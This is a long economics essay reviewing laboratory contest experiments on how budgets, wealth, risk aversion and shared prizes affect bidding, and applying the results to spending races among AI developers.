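A bid of 90 is a less costly mistake than not bidding, so players should make it fairly often. Moving from Low to Medium adds the bids between 90 and 180, some of which are not very costly, and the average rises. Moving from Medium to High adds only bids above the value of the prize, which are certain to lose money. Chowdhury and Moffatt (2016), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, explain that the model therefore predicts a rise that becomes less steep as the budget grows, rather than a fall.

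In a rough calculation, the model reproduces the mean bid in Medium if λ is about 0.019, which means that players choose a bid about a sixth less often if it earns 10 tokens less than another bid. With the same λ, the model predicts a mean of about 45 in Low and 85 in High. The actual means were 46.4 and 45.9, so the prediction is close for Low but nearly double the actual mean for High.

The good fit in Low is weak evidence for the model, since players who picked numbers at random would also have averaged 45. In High the prediction is wrong by almost 40 tokens. Players in Wealth bid as little as those in High, although they could lose no more than those in Medium. The model predicts the same mean in Wealth as in Medium, because the payment of 360 did not change which bids were available or how much each would earn. Assuming that people took more care in High because they could lose three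 times as much in a round would not explain the low bids in Wealth.

Mistakes may still explain part of the rise from Low to Medium, but they are only one of several possible causes of overbidding. In *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019) list others, including the pleasure of winning, a wish to earn more than one's opponents, and impulsiveness. In their own experiment, 188 students bid both individually and in pairs, and sent their partners messages explaining the bids they suggested. Students whose messages stressed winning tended to bid more, as did those who expected high bids from their opponents.

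The pleasure of winning could explain why people overbid in all four treatments, but it does not easily explain the differences between them. If money matters less to richer players and they enjoy winning just as much, they should be willing to pay more to win. But the students in Wealth, who were richer than those in Medium, bid less.

### What other contest experiments show

In 2013 the economist Roman Sheremeta pooled 39 results from 30 experiments on Tullock contests. For each result he calculated the overbidding rate, the amount by which the average bid exceeded the equilibrium bid, divided by the equilibrium bid. (In Medium this rate was 74 percent.) He then fitted a straight line relating the overbidding rate to the ratio of the budget to the prize. On that line, the rate rose by 43 percentage points for each increase in the budget equal to the value of the prize.

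Chowdhury and Moffatt also fitted a curve to the same data, because a straight line cannot show a rise followed by a fall. They did this by adding the square of the relative budget to the regression. The coefficient is 2.373 on the relative budget and −0.815 on its square, and both are statistically significant. The overbidding rate peaks where the budget is 2.373/(2 × 0.815), or 1.46, times the prize, with a confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.73. With a prize of 180, that is a budget of about 263, between Medium and High.

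Sheremeta's collection predates the experiment with Low, Medium and High budgets, so the curve can be tested against the experiment's results. The full regression also includes the number of players and whether they keep the same opponents. The table compares the regression's predictions with the error model's.

| Treatment | Actual mean bid | Curve from earlier experiments | Error model |
|---|---|---|---|
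| Low | 46.4 | 45 | 45 |
| Medium | 69.5 | 68 | 69.5 (by construction) |
| High | 45.9 | −3 | 85 |
| Wealth | 46.6 | 68 | 69.5 |

The curve predicts bids very well in Low and Medium, which is good evidence that the rise between them is a regular feature of contest experiments and not peculiar to one group of students. In High it predicts a negative bid, which is impossible. Budgets in the earlier experiments reached only about twice the prize, so the curve cannot be trusted at three times the prize.

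The evidence that bids fall as budgets grow further is much weaker, even within the range that the earlier experiments cover. For a contest with the same prize and number of players, the curve drops only from about 75 tokens at its peak to about 65 when the budget is twice the prize. Chowdhury and Moffatt also fitted separate straight lines to the data for budgets below and above the prize. Bids rose significantly with the budget below the prize, but their decline above it was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). They accept that the data are also consistent with the error model, in which bids keep rising but ever more slowly.

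The pooled data also do not separate wealth from spending power. Sheremeta measured the budget by the range of possible bids and ignored money that players could not bid. By this measure, the Wealth and Medium treatments have the same budget, so the curve predicts 68 for both. Chowdhury and Moffatt interpret the falling part of the curve as a wealth effect, but the support for this comes from the experiment with the Wealth treatment, not from the pooled data.

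Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the same 39 results and added measures of cultural differences between the five countries where the experiments took place. The curve kept its shape, with a peak at about 1.36 times the prize. It is therefore less likely to depend on the choice of control variables, but the reanalysis adds no new data. They acknowledge that the collection falls short of good practice for pooled analysis. Many of the original studies do not report how precise their averages are, so a small, noisy experiment counts as much as a large one. Subhasish Chowdhury is an author of both reanalyses and of the original experiment.

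Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment. Many other studies support the rise from Low to Medium, but the evidence for the fall from Medium to High comes mainly from this experiment, where the fall appeared in two separate treatments.

### One large payment or many small ones

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Endowment Effects in Contests*, Price and Sheremeta (2011) had 96 students at Purdue University compete in groups of four for a prize of 120 francs, an experimental currency. The equilibrium bid was 22.5 francs. Half the students received 120 francs in each of the 30 rounds, while the other half received 600 francs, worth $10, only at the start. No one could bid more than 120 francs in a round.

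The students with the single large payment bid 52.2 on average, compared with 42.8 for those who received a new budget in every round. The first group lost about 22 francs per round and the second about 13. The gap was still there in the second half of the experiment, when the students had plenty of experience.

However, the two groups were equally rich. The experimenters paid out only five rounds, so a student who never bid would have earned $10 in either version. The versions differed in when students received the money and how they might have thought about it. Price and Sheremeta suggest that people take more risks after receiving a large sum, as some gamblers do with their winnings. In line with this, risk-averse students bid less when they received a budget every round, but risk aversion had no significant effect among those who received the lump sum.

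The result therefore doesn't contradict the wealth effect, but makes it harder to measure. If the way people receive the same amount of money can change their bids by a fifth, some of the difference between Medium and Wealth may be due to presentation. The direction of this bias isn't obvious. The students in Wealth received a lump sum at the start, which Price and Sheremeta's evidence suggests made them bid more, so the true wealth effect could be larger than 23 tokens. However, they could not bid their lump sum, whereas the students at Purdue could use theirs to cover losses.

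It may also matter whether people have earned their budgets. *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests* reports that subjects overbid less when they have to earn the money first. The students in Low, Medium and High were given theirs. If AI companies behave in the same way, those funded by investors may race harder than those that fund research from revenue. But unlike students in a laboratory, a company's managers must answer to investors for how they use the money.

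### Applying the result to AI developers

The experiment shows that bids do not keep rising with the budget, but three budget levels are too few to show where they begin to fall. Bids could peak at any budget between 90 and 540 tokens. For example, they might rise until the budget is twice the prize and then drop sharply. Testing budgets of 270 and 360 tokens would have narrowed the range.

Bids were highest in Medium, where the budget equaled the prize, and low in High, where the budget was three times the prize. An AI company that has $100 billion to spend and expects to gain $1 trillion by winning has a budget of only a tenth of the prize, well below even the ratio in Low. If bids depend on this ratio, giving the company more money would probably intensify the race, and it would need far more before extra money had the opposite effect. But the experiment held the prize fixed, so it cannot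 show whether players respond to the ratio or to the absolute amount of money they have.

The students also faced much smaller stakes than a company does. They earned £13.41 on average for about an hour, including their winnings from the gamble. If a payment of £10.80 made them less eager to win £1.08 in a single round, the reason may apply only to small sums and short sessions. For example, they may have felt that they had earned enough for one afternoon. A board of directors is unlikely to feel this way, and investors may want a company to pursue further gains however much it already has.

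Each player's budget was also renewed every round, whatever they had bid before. An AI developer that spends heavily on one generation of models may have less left for the next, which gives it a reason to hold back that the students did not have. If the developer can easily raise more money afterward, its situation is closer to the students'.

All three players in a group always had the same budget, so the experiment shows what happens when everyone becomes richer together, but not when only one developer raises a large sum. Fallucchi and colleagues did study unequal resources, but in two-player contests. If just one of three players received the extra 360 tokens, that player might bid less, and the others could respond to a weaker opponent by bidding more or less.

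The winner of each round also took the entire prize. Several AI companies can earn large revenues at once, so the gap between winning and losing may be smaller than the whole value of the market. Other experiments have tested contests in which players share the prize.

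## Whether greater wealth weakens the motive to compete

Baik and colleagues attribute their richer students' low bids to risk aversion, which means valuing each additional unit of money less than the one before. A richer player therefore values a fixed prize less, but also places less value on the tokens it bids. Wealth weakens the motive to compete only if it reduces the value of the prize more than it reduces the cost of bidding.

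Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The Power of Money*, analyse whether greater wealth weakens the motive to compete in two-player contests. They find that the answer depends on whether the players pay in money and whether they win money. Their results therefore give no general support to the claims that the rich lobby more or that poverty leads to conflict.

### What rivals pay and what they win

Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function, which assigns a level of well-being to each amount of money. A common choice is the logarithm, under which doubling a person's money always adds the same amount of well-being, whether the money goes from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

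Wealth clearly weakens the motive to compete when rivals pay with effort and win money. Schroyen and Treich call this an ability contest and give competitive sport and selection through education as examples. Being rich doesn't make training any less tiring, but it does make the prize money less valuable. With three rivals, logarithmic utility and a constant cost for each unit of effort, each rival's effort is proportional to

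ln((w + V)/w),

where w is its wealth and V is the prize. For a prize of 180, this is ln 3 at a wealth of 90, ln 2 at 180 and ln 4/3 at 540. The richest rivals therefore make only about a quarter of the effort that the poorest make. If each further unit of effort is more tiring than the last, effort still falls, but more slowly.

Greater wealth strengthens the motive to compete when rivals spend money to win something that money can't measure, such as prestige. Schroyen and Treich call this a privilege contest, and their examples include campaign contributions and wars fought purely for ideology. The prize is worth as much to a rich rival as to a poor one, but the rich rival gives up less well-being for each unit it spends. If winning feels as good as doubling one's money, each of three rivals with logarithmic utility spends about 13 percent of its wealth, however rich it is.

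When rivals spend money to win money, as they did in the laboratory, greater wealth makes both the money they bid and the money they could win matter less to them. The table compares the three kinds of contest, each with three equally rich rivals.

| Wealth of each rival | Effort for a money prize (poorest = 100) | Money spent on prestige | Money spent on a money prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 12 | 25.3 |
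| 180 | 63 | 24 | 32.0 |
| 540 | 26 | 72 | 37.5 |

Schroyen and Treich also ask what happens when only one of two players gets richer. In a contest for prestige, the richer player spends more than the poorer one. If the richer player gains money, it spends more and the poorer player spends less. If the poorer player gains money, both spend more because the contest becomes closer. In the raffle for 100, the leader also spent more when the laggard had a higher spending limit.

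In an ability contest, the poorer player makes more effort than the richer one. Extra wealth for the richer player reduces both players' effort, while extra wealth for the poorer player reduces its own effort and increases the richer player's.

Moving a little money from one player to the other matters much less. In Schroyen and Treich's numerical examples, one for each kind of contest, making two equally rich players slightly unequal changes total effort by at most about 0.2 percent.

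### When money buys a chance of more money

The appendix to the laboratory study contains a model of this case. In equilibrium, N identical rivals with a budget E, a prize V and a utility function u each make the bid b that satisfies

(N − 1)/(N²b) × [u(V + E − b) − u(E − b)] = (1/N) × u′(V + E − b) + ((N − 1)/N) × u′(E − b).

The left side is the benefit of bidding one more unit, which is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the difference in well-being between winning and losing. The right side is the cost of that unit, where u′ is the well-being that one more unit of money would add, averaged over the one-in-N chance of winning and the chance of losing. For a risk-neutral rival, u′ is always 1 and the formula reduces to the baseline bid of (N − 1)V/N².

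With logarithmic utility and three rivals, the condition becomes

2/(9b) × ln((V + E − b)/(E − b)) = 1/(3(V + E − b)) + 2/(3(E − b)).

With a prize of 180 and a budget of 180, a bid of 32.0 makes both sides of the equation equal to about 0.0055. The bid is 25.3 with a budget of 90 and 37.5 with a budget of 540. It rises with the budget towards the risk-neutral bid of 40.

Suppose a rival bids 30 in both Medium and High. Its larger budget in High reduces the benefit of bidding another unit by 62 percent, because winning matters less, but reduces the cost by 67 percent. The cost falls further because a rival usually loses, and extra wealth makes the most difference to a loser, who has the least money left. The benefit then exceeds the cost, so the rival bids more than 30 in High.

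Schroyen and Treich give a more general reason why richer contestants should bid more. Bidding is a kind of gambling, since it uses up money to improve the chance of a prize, and people usually become more willing to take a gamble of a given size as they get richer. Schroyen and Treich prove that bids in a two-player contest rise with wealth if an additional, unrelated risk makes people more cautious about the risks they already face.

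In their example with logarithmic utility, two players compete for a prize of 10 in a contest somewhat more decisive than a raffle. Raising each player's wealth from 10 to 18 increases total spending from about 6.6 to 7.2. No further increase in wealth could raise the total much, because even risk-neutral players would spend only 7.5.

Wealth does not affect bids under constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a person is equally reluctant to take a gamble of a given size at any level of wealth. Extra money shrinks both sides of the equilibrium condition by the same factor, so the equilibrium bid stays the same. For example, at one level of this risk aversion, the equilibrium bid is 25.7 tokens at all three of the laboratory's budgets.

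The next table assumes constant relative risk aversion, which means that a person is equally reluctant to gamble a given share of their wealth however rich they are. When relative risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling a person's wealth halves the value to them of another unit of money. When it is 5, doubling their wealth reduces that value to one thirty-second of what it was.

| Treatment | Actual mean bid | Relative risk aversion 0.5 | Relative risk aversion 1 | Relative risk aversion 5 |
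|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46.4 | 31.8 | 25.3 | 6.8 |
| Medium | 69.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 13.0 |
| High | 45.9 | 38.8 | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| Wealth | 46.6 | 38.8 | 37.5 | 26.9 |

The model correctly predicts equal bids in High and Wealth. Only a player's total money matters in the equation, as long as the budget covers the bid, and players in both treatments had 540 tokens in total. But the model also predicts that these players would bid more than players in Medium, and they bid about a third less.

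It also predicts bids that are too low, all of them below 40, when the actual means are all above 40. Assuming that the students enjoyed risk would not do much to close this gap either. If their taste for a gamble of a given size does not depend on their wealth, the equilibrium bid cannot exceed about 44, far below the mean of 69.5 in Medium.

### An error in the published example

Baik and colleagues give a numerical example to show that risk aversion can make bids rise and then fall as budgets grow. With three players, a prize of 100 and a relative risk aversion of 5, they report that the bid falls from 21.222 at a budget of 1,982 to 21.189 at a budget of 2,360. Solving their condition again gives bids of 21.211 and 21.382, so the bid rises between these budgets.

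This is a fresh calculation rather than a published correction, and the journal does not appear to have issued one. It is easy to check. Write x for the money a loser has left, which is E − b, and k for x/(x + 100). With these numbers, the equilibrium condition simplifies to

b = x(1 − k⁴)/(6(2 + k⁵)).

At a budget of 2,360, a bid of 21.382 leaves x = 2,338.618 and gives k = 0.95899, so the right side equals the bid, 21.382. The published bid of 21.189 leaves x = 2,338.811, but the right side is still about 21.38. At that bid, the benefit of bidding another unit is about 0.9 percent greater than the cost, so a player would want to bid more.

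The mistake also explains why the paper reports a negative slope. Its slope formula gives the reported value of −0.00003 at the published bid, but about +0.0004 at 21.382. The sign is wrong because the paper evaluates the formula at a bid that is slightly too low, not because of the formula itself.

A larger budget would not make the bid fall either. With three players and constant relative risk aversion, the bid always rises with the budget and approaches the risk-neutral bid, which is 22.2 in this example. At a budget of 200 it is only about 12.1, so almost all of the increase occurs at budgets far below those the authors consider.

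Even if the published figures were correct, they would explain little of the fall in bids seen in the laboratory. The bid would fall by about 0.15 percent as the budget rose from roughly 20 to 24 times the prize. In the laboratory, the mean bid fell by a third when the budget rose from one to three times the prize. The authors acknowledge that their example needs a relatively high budget to produce a fall.

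This doesn't affect the experimental result, but it makes the reason for the fall much less certain, because the example was the authors' only demonstration that ordinary risk aversion could produce it.

### Whether another form of risk aversion could work

Bids can still fall with wealth in the general model, for example if utility is quadratic, meaning that the value of another token declines linearly to zero. If it reaches zero at 720 tokens, the most that a player in High could have after winning a round, the equilibrium bids are 38.0 in Low, 37.7 in Medium and 32.1 in High.

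Bids are now lower in High than in Medium, but by less than 6 tokens, compared with about 24 in the experiment. The assumption behind this drop is also implausible, because quadratic utility makes people less willing to take a given gamble as they get richer, and economists normally assume the opposite.

This example also depends on the number of players. Schroyen and Treich find that with only two players, bids don't depend on wealth under quadratic utility. A player in a three-way contest loses more often, so the cost of bidding depends more on how well off losers are.

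Baik and colleagues compare their finding to a well-known pattern in labour economics, in which people work more as wages rise but less once they are well paid. However, workers give up time and effort, so their situation is closer to an ability contest. Wealth makes wages less valuable to workers without making the work less tiring, whereas the students spent tokens, which wealth also makes less valuable.

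The students' choices among gambles do not support the explanation either. After allowing for other factors, those who chose the riskier gambles bid only an estimated 0.09 tokens less than the others, with a standard error of about 1.4.

### Other reasons why richer students might bid less

Wealth can explain the result only if the students thought about the laboratory's money separately from their other wealth, which economists call narrow framing. A student with £1,000 in savings has the equivalent of 33,333 tokens. If students with logarithmic utility counted those savings, their equilibrium bids in Medium and High would differ by less than a thousandth of a token.

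Narrow framing is plausible, since people often treat a game as separate from their savings. It explains why £10.80 could matter at all, but not why it would reduce bids. The calculations above already exclude the students' other money, and they still predict higher bids in High and Wealth.

People may instead judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point. If the reference point is the amount they have at the start of a round, winning is a gain of 180 − b and losing is a loss of b. Neither amount depends on the budget, so this theory predicts the same bids in Medium, High and Wealth, however strongly people dislike losses.

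An earnings target could make bids fall. Suppose a student hopes to leave with £16.20, the amount a student who never bid would earn in High or Wealth, and values each token beyond that half as much as the ones before it. If we treat each round as the only one that counts, the equilibrium bid is 40 in Low and Medium but about 28 in High and Wealth. This drop of just under a third is close to the one in the experiment.

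However, the size of the fall depends heavily on the target. If students hoped for £12, those in High and Wealth would already be past it even when they lost. Each token would be worth half as much to them whether they spent it or won it, so the two reductions would cancel and they would bid 40 again. A target also can't explain why students in Medium bid far more than 40. This explanation is only a possibility, which future experiments could test, perhaps by asking students in advance how much they hope to earn.

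The pleasure of winning makes the fall in bids harder to explain, because it should lead richer players to bid more. A model with logarithmic utility and a fixed pleasure of winning, set to match the mean bid of 69.5 in Medium, predicts 41 in Low, fairly close to the actual 46.4. But it predicts about 158 in High and Wealth, more than three times what students actually bid.

If we leave out risk aversion, the pleasure of winning would have to be worth about 133 tokens in Medium but only 30 in Wealth, so the payment of 360 tokens would have to make winning much less enjoyable. The repeated reminders of that payment might have done this, but then the explanation would be a change in attitude to the game rather than risk aversion.

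Another possibility is that students judged the prize against everything they had earned, but felt the loss of each token bid equally however much they had. Bidding would then resemble effort in an ability contest, where wealth does reduce the motive to compete. With logarithmic utility, bids would fall by 58 percent from Medium to High, compared with the actual fall of 34 percent. But they would also fall from Low to Medium, whereas actual bids rose by half.

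An experiment could separate some of these explanations by having players earn their chances of winning through a tedious task instead of buying them with tokens. Under standard theory, giving these players a payment of 360 tokens should reduce their effort. If the payment reduced effort and token bids by similar amounts, that would suggest that players do not treat spent tokens as ordinary money.

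### Income and conflict outside the laboratory

Field evidence on wealth and conflict comes mainly from civil wars. Baik and colleagues cite Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), who found that income losses caused by low rainfall increased conflict in sub-Saharan Africa. This finding seems to support the idea that poorer people have more to gain from fighting. But Ciccone (2011) applied a different statistical method to the same data and found no such relationship.

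Even if the original finding is right, it does not show that wealth weakens the motive to spend money on a contest. Fighters contribute their time, which is worth less in a drought because they can earn less from farming. Poverty could therefore lead more people to fight because they give up less income by doing so, not because they value the prize more.

Expectations may matter as well as present wealth. In an experiment by Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), reported in *War and Peace*, players chose between keeping the status quo and challenging a rival. Conflict was most common when economic prospects were getting worse and least common when they were improving. The researchers explain the difference by psychological costs and by reciprocity, the tendency to treat others as they treat us.

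This result suggests that not all increases in resources have the same effect. An AI developer that raises money while its market is growing may have less reason to challenge its rivals than one that raises the same amount because it fears falling behind. However, the experiment offers only indirect evidence about compute budgets, because its players decided whether to start a conflict, whereas AI developers are already competing and decide how much to spend.

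### Whether companies have wealth effects

A company does not enjoy money, so it has no obvious reason to value an extra billion dollars less when it is rich. Any wealth effect has to come from the people who own or run it.

Shareholders usually spread their savings over many companies. For a shareholder with logarithmic utility whose wealth is 100 times the prize, the equilibrium bid in the three-player contest is 39.93. Doubling the shareholder's wealth raises the bid to 39.97. Such shareholders would want the company to behave almost exactly like the risk-neutral rivals in the baseline, whose bids don't depend on their budgets.

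This argument is weaker if the prize is very large. Success in AI could change the value of a shareholder's whole portfolio, so even a well-diversified investor might not be risk-neutral about it. Such an investor might also own shares in several of the rivals, and would then gain little when one takes the prize from another and would prefer all of them to spend less. But this reason for restraint comes from owning the competitors, so it would apply to poor investors as well as rich ones.

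Managers have different motives because they make decisions with other people's money. Suppose a manager receives 1 percent of the prize but bears only half a percent of the cost of bidding. Relative to the prize, the manager then counts each unit of spending at half its real cost. In the baseline contest with a prize of 180, such managers would each bid 80 instead of 40. The higher bid does not come from wealth, but it means that budgets limit spending more often. A budget of 60 would not restrict a company run for its shareholders, but it would restrict one run by this manager, who would spend any additional money on the race until the bid reached 80.

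If managers own a lot of their company's shares, their personal wealth rises and falls with its value. They may become more willing to take risks as the company grows, as in the models with constant relative risk aversion. Or they may become more cautious if most of their wealth is at stake and they could keep it by avoiding a risky project. The company's cash balance alone does not show which is more likely.

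Some founders may care more about power or status than about money. Schroyen and Treich describe the prize in a privilege contest as prestige or "ego-utility", and being the first to build a transformative AI system would be such a prize for these founders. Greater wealth would then intensify the race, because each dollar spent matters less to a richer founder, who still wants the prize just as much. Giving money to the poorer of two such founders would make both spend more, while giving it to the richer one would discourage the poorer one.

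The same analysis applies to founders who want to win because they believe they would develop AI more safely than their rivals. Becoming richer need not make winning less valuable to them, since their goal is not money either.

Companies may also compete harder when losing would destroy them. Schroyen and Treich discuss a model by Skaperdas and Gan in which the loser is left with nothing and the winner keeps whatever it did not spend. A richer rival has more to lose, so wealth increases the value of winning. With three risk-neutral rivals, each bids 40 percent of its wealth, or 36, 72 and 216 at the laboratory's three budgets. The model could describe a start-up that would go bankrupt if it fell behind, but it fits a large technology company much less well because such a company has other businesses to fall back on.

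The strongest case for wealth reducing competition concerns researchers, who contribute long hours as well as skill and are rewarded partly with money. Once their shares have made them rich, some may prefer to work less, as in an ability contest. A company with a larger budget could offer them more money, but this would motivate them less as they got richer. Researchers who care mainly about discovery or prestige would have less reason to slow down, because wealth does not make those rewards less valuable to them.

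Schroyen and Treich add that large companies may have more to gain from winning. Their example is lobbying, where a favourable rule is likely to be worth more to a large firm than to a small one. In AI, a company with more customers can earn more from the same improvement to its model. Its bids would rise with its size even if every company were risk-neutral, because growth would increase the prize.

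## Shared prizes and budgets that can grow

In most of the contests discussed so far, one rival takes the whole prize and nobody can bid more than a fixed budget. Neither assumption fits AI developers very well. Several developers can earn large revenues at once, and one that runs short of money can ask investors for more. Its budget is then elastic, meaning that it can be enlarged, at a cost, when the expected prize justifies it.

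When rivals share the prize and can raise money, the standard theory predicts that spending will rise to a plateau and stay there, even if finance becomes easier. Spending would fall only if something else changed as companies got richer, such as how much the losers earn or how many companies find it worthwhile to compete.

### What the losers earn

A rival that earns something even when it loses bids only for the difference between winning and losing. This prize gap equals the whole prize only when the winner takes all. If the winner receives W and each loser receives L, a rival that bids b can expect

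L + (W − L) × b/(b + S) + E − b,

where S is again the sum of the others' bids and E is the rival's budget. Like the budget, L is a constant, so it has no effect on which bid is best. The gap W − L replaces the prize in the baseline formula, and the equilibrium bid becomes (N − 1)(W − L)/N².

Suppose the winner of the three-way contest still receives 180, but each loser now receives 60. The gap between winning and losing is then 120, so each rival bids 26.7 instead of 40. Race intensity falls from 120 to 80, even though the rivals now receive 300 between them rather than 180. If the total payout stays at 180, with 100 for the winner and 40 for each loser, each rival bids only 13.3. The size of the AI market is therefore a poor guide to how hard companies will race for it, because a very large market could produce a mild race if every developer earns a lot from it.

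The same principle applies when there is a separate prize for each rank. Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, point out that subtracting the lowest prize from every prize leaves the rivals' incentives unchanged. In the contests they study, prizes are always awarded in order of effort. If three identical rivals compete and each unit of effort costs the same, together they spend 180 on average whether the prizes are 180, 0 and 0 or 90, 90 and 0. They spend only 60 if the prizes are 100, 40 and 40. The last-place company's income matters most here because the rivals spend, on average, everything the prizes offer above that amount.

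In a raffle, a prize for the runner-up reduces spending, but by less than splitting the same money equally among the losers. Suppose three rivals compete, the winner receives 120 and the runner-up 60, and a second raffle between the two losers decides who comes second. Each rival bids 30 in equilibrium. If each loser instead receives 30 whatever they bid, each rival bids 20. Bids are higher with a runner-up prize because rivals who lose first place still have second place to compete for.

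Payments to losers also make losing less painful for risk-averse rivals. With logarithmic utility and a budget of 180, each of three rivals bids 32.0 when the winner takes a prize of 180. If each loser receives 60, the bid falls to 24.1, a drop of a quarter, compared with a third for risk-neutral rivals.

### Prizes that rivals divide in proportion to their bids

Companies might instead divide the market in proportion to what they spend. A rival that bids b then receives the fraction b/(b + S) of the prize for certain, rather than that chance of winning all of it. A risk-neutral rival values a sure 60 the same as a one-in-three chance of 180, so it still bids 40. This kind of sharing does not reduce the race, because a rival that bids nothing still gets nothing. The same is true if the rivals divide part of the prize this way and compete in a raffle for the rest.

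When rivals divide the prize, each possible bid leads to a single, certain payoff, given the others' bids. Anyone who prefers more money to less will choose the bid with the highest payoff, however rich or cautious they are. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014) note in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments* that the equilibrium bid, (N − 1)V/N², does not depend on the players' attitudes to risk. Rivals with logarithmic utility, whose bids in a raffle rise with the budget, would bid 40 at all three of the laboratory's budgets if they divided the prize, so risk aversion could not explain a rise or fall in their bids.

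Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, point out that this contest is equivalent to a standard model of business competition in which each firm decides how much to produce and customers spend a fixed total whatever the price. Suppose customers spend 180 in total, and three firms each produce 40 units at a cost of 1 per unit. The price is then 180/120 = 1.5, so each firm takes in 60 and makes a profit of 20, the same figures as in the raffle. If AI companies simply build capacity and sell it at the market price, a race between them may look much like competition in any other industry.

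Real market shares are less certain than this, because a company does not know how well its research will turn out or exactly how much its rivals are spending. Companies that share a market therefore still face some risk, and wealth could still affect how much cautious owners bid, though presumably less than when one company takes everything.

### Experiments with shared prizes

Chowdhury and his co-authors had 144 students at the University of East Anglia compete in groups of four for a prize of 80 francs. The students played 30 contests and changed groups after each one. Half played raffles for the prize, and half divided it in proportion to their bids. Within each half, some paid one franc for each unit they bid, while others paid b²/30 francs for a bid of b, which made high bids expensive. The equilibrium bid was 15 in all four versions.

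When high bids were expensive, dividing the prize lowered the average bid by more than 11, which removed about two thirds of the overbidding. When every unit cost one franc, dividing the prize made no significant difference. Students who divided the prize in that version still lost money on average, so they must have bid more than 20.

Dividing the prize also made bids more consistent, both between students and from round to round for each student. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that people may learn more easily when they divide the prize, because their earnings show directly whether they bid too much. In a raffle, people may not notice a bad decision if they win by luck. Dividing the prize also leaves no clear winner, which may reduce the pleasure of winning, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

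In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020), 144 students at Purdue University each played 20 rounds of both kinds of contest, in pairs that changed every round. The budget and the prize were both 100 francs, and an effort of e cost e²/100. The computer multiplied each student's effort by a random number to give their performance, which determined their share of the prize or their chance of winning it. The random number was between 0.5 and 1.5 in half of the sessions (low noise) and between 0 and 2 in the others (high noise).

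Dividing the prize reduced average effort from 51.3 to 45.2 with low noise (equilibrium 34.6) and from 46.1 to 42.4 with high noise (equilibrium 31.1). Both differences were statistically significant. Spending fell by a larger percentage than effort, because high efforts cost disproportionately more. The students' average earnings imply that spending in the low-noise sessions fell by about a quarter, from 30.3 francs to 22.9.

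Cason and colleagues also measured the students' attitudes to risk. The more cautious students chose efforts about 5.7 lower than the others in the raffle, but only 3.2 lower when they divided the prize, a difference that was marginally significant. This fits the idea that risk aversion matters less when rivals share the prize. It should still matter somewhat, because the random numbers made earnings uncertain even then.

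In the experiment by Fallucchi and colleagues, 123 students at the University of Nottingham played in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds. Each student received 1,000 points per round and competed for a prize of 1,000 points. Some saw only their own results after each round, while others also saw what each rival had bid and earned. The table shows average bids as a percentage of the equilibrium bid. For this experiment, the average covers the last 30 rounds.

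| Experiment | Raffle | Divided prize |
|---|---|---|
| Cason and colleagues, low noise | 148% | 131% |
| Cason and colleagues, high noise | 148% | 136% |
| Fallucchi and colleagues, own results only | 166% | 98% |
| Fallucchi and colleagues, all results | 113% | 119% |

Dividing the prize eliminated overbidding on average when students saw only their own results. Dividing it made no significant difference when they saw everyone's results. Seeing rivals' results lowered bids in the raffle but raised them when students divided the prize.

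Imitation can explain part of the increase. As long as total bids are below the value of the prize, each point a student bids returns more than one point, so the highest bidder earns the most. If the others copy that student, total bids rise until they equal the value of the prize. The students mostly moved towards the bid that would have earned them the most against their rivals' previous bids, but also towards the most successful player's bid.

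AI developers that publish their accounts and announce their data centres may be more like the students in the experiment who saw everything. If so, sharing the market might not restrain their spending much. Investors who compare developers' earnings could even encourage the imitation that raised the students' bids.

None of these three experiments varied the budget, so they cannot show whether bids rise and then fall as the budget grows when rivals share the prize. Students could bid up to 80 francs in the first, 100 francs in the second and 1,000 points in the third.

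In the first 30 rounds, Nottingham students who played the raffle and saw only their own results bid 173 percent of the equilibrium, almost the same as the 174 percent in Baik and colleagues' medium-budget treatment, which also had three fixed rivals and a budget equal to the prize. Students with the same information who divided the prize bid 126 percent. An experiment could test whether risk aversion caused the fall in bids between the medium and high budgets by repeating the low, medium and high budgets with a divided prize. If it did, the fall should disappear. If the fall remained, an explanation such as an earnings target would become more plausible.

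### How much investors will advance

Suppose investors advance each of N rivals a fraction *a* of the prize V. The advance limits a rival's bid only if *a*V is less than the equilibrium bid of (N − 1)V/N², or equivalently if *a* is below (N − 1)/N². That threshold is 25 percent for two rivals, 22 percent for three and 9 percent for ten.

As with fixed budgets, total bids rise with the advance until they reach this threshold and then level off. The threshold is the same whatever the size of the prize.

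Investors who agree with the developers about the prize have little reason to set a limit this low. With three equal rivals, an investor who receives all of a developer's winnings can expect 60 from a prize of 180, so it can advance up to 60 and still break even, but the developer wants to bid only 40. With N equal rivals, the break-even advance is V/N, which is always more than the equilibrium bid.

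A limit is more likely if investors are less optimistic than the developers. Investors who think the prize is worth only 100 will advance no more than 33.3, which is too little for a developer that values it at 180. Good news that persuades these investors would then increase spending even if the developers' view did not change.

### When each further unit of money costs more to raise

An elastic budget usually has no sharp limit. A company can raise more money, but it may have to sell shares at a lower price or pay a higher rate of interest. We can represent this by assuming that a bid of b costs b + kb² in total, where k measures how quickly finance becomes more expensive. Chowdhury and his co-authors give a general equilibrium condition for costs that rise in this way, which here becomes

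b + 2kb² = (N − 1)V/N².

With three rivals and a prize of 180, the right side is 40. The table shows what happens as finance becomes easier for all three.

| k | Each rival's bid | Total bids | Total bids and finance costs | Each rival's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.6 | 46.8 | 83.4 | 32.2 |
| 0.005 | 30.6 | 91.9 | 105.9 | 24.7 |
| 0 | 40 | 120 | 120 | 20 |

As finance gets cheaper, bids rise towards 40 but no higher, because rivals would bid 40 if money were freely available. Finance costs hold down all three rivals' bids at once, so each rival is worse off without those costs. Any one rival would still welcome cheaper finance for itself.

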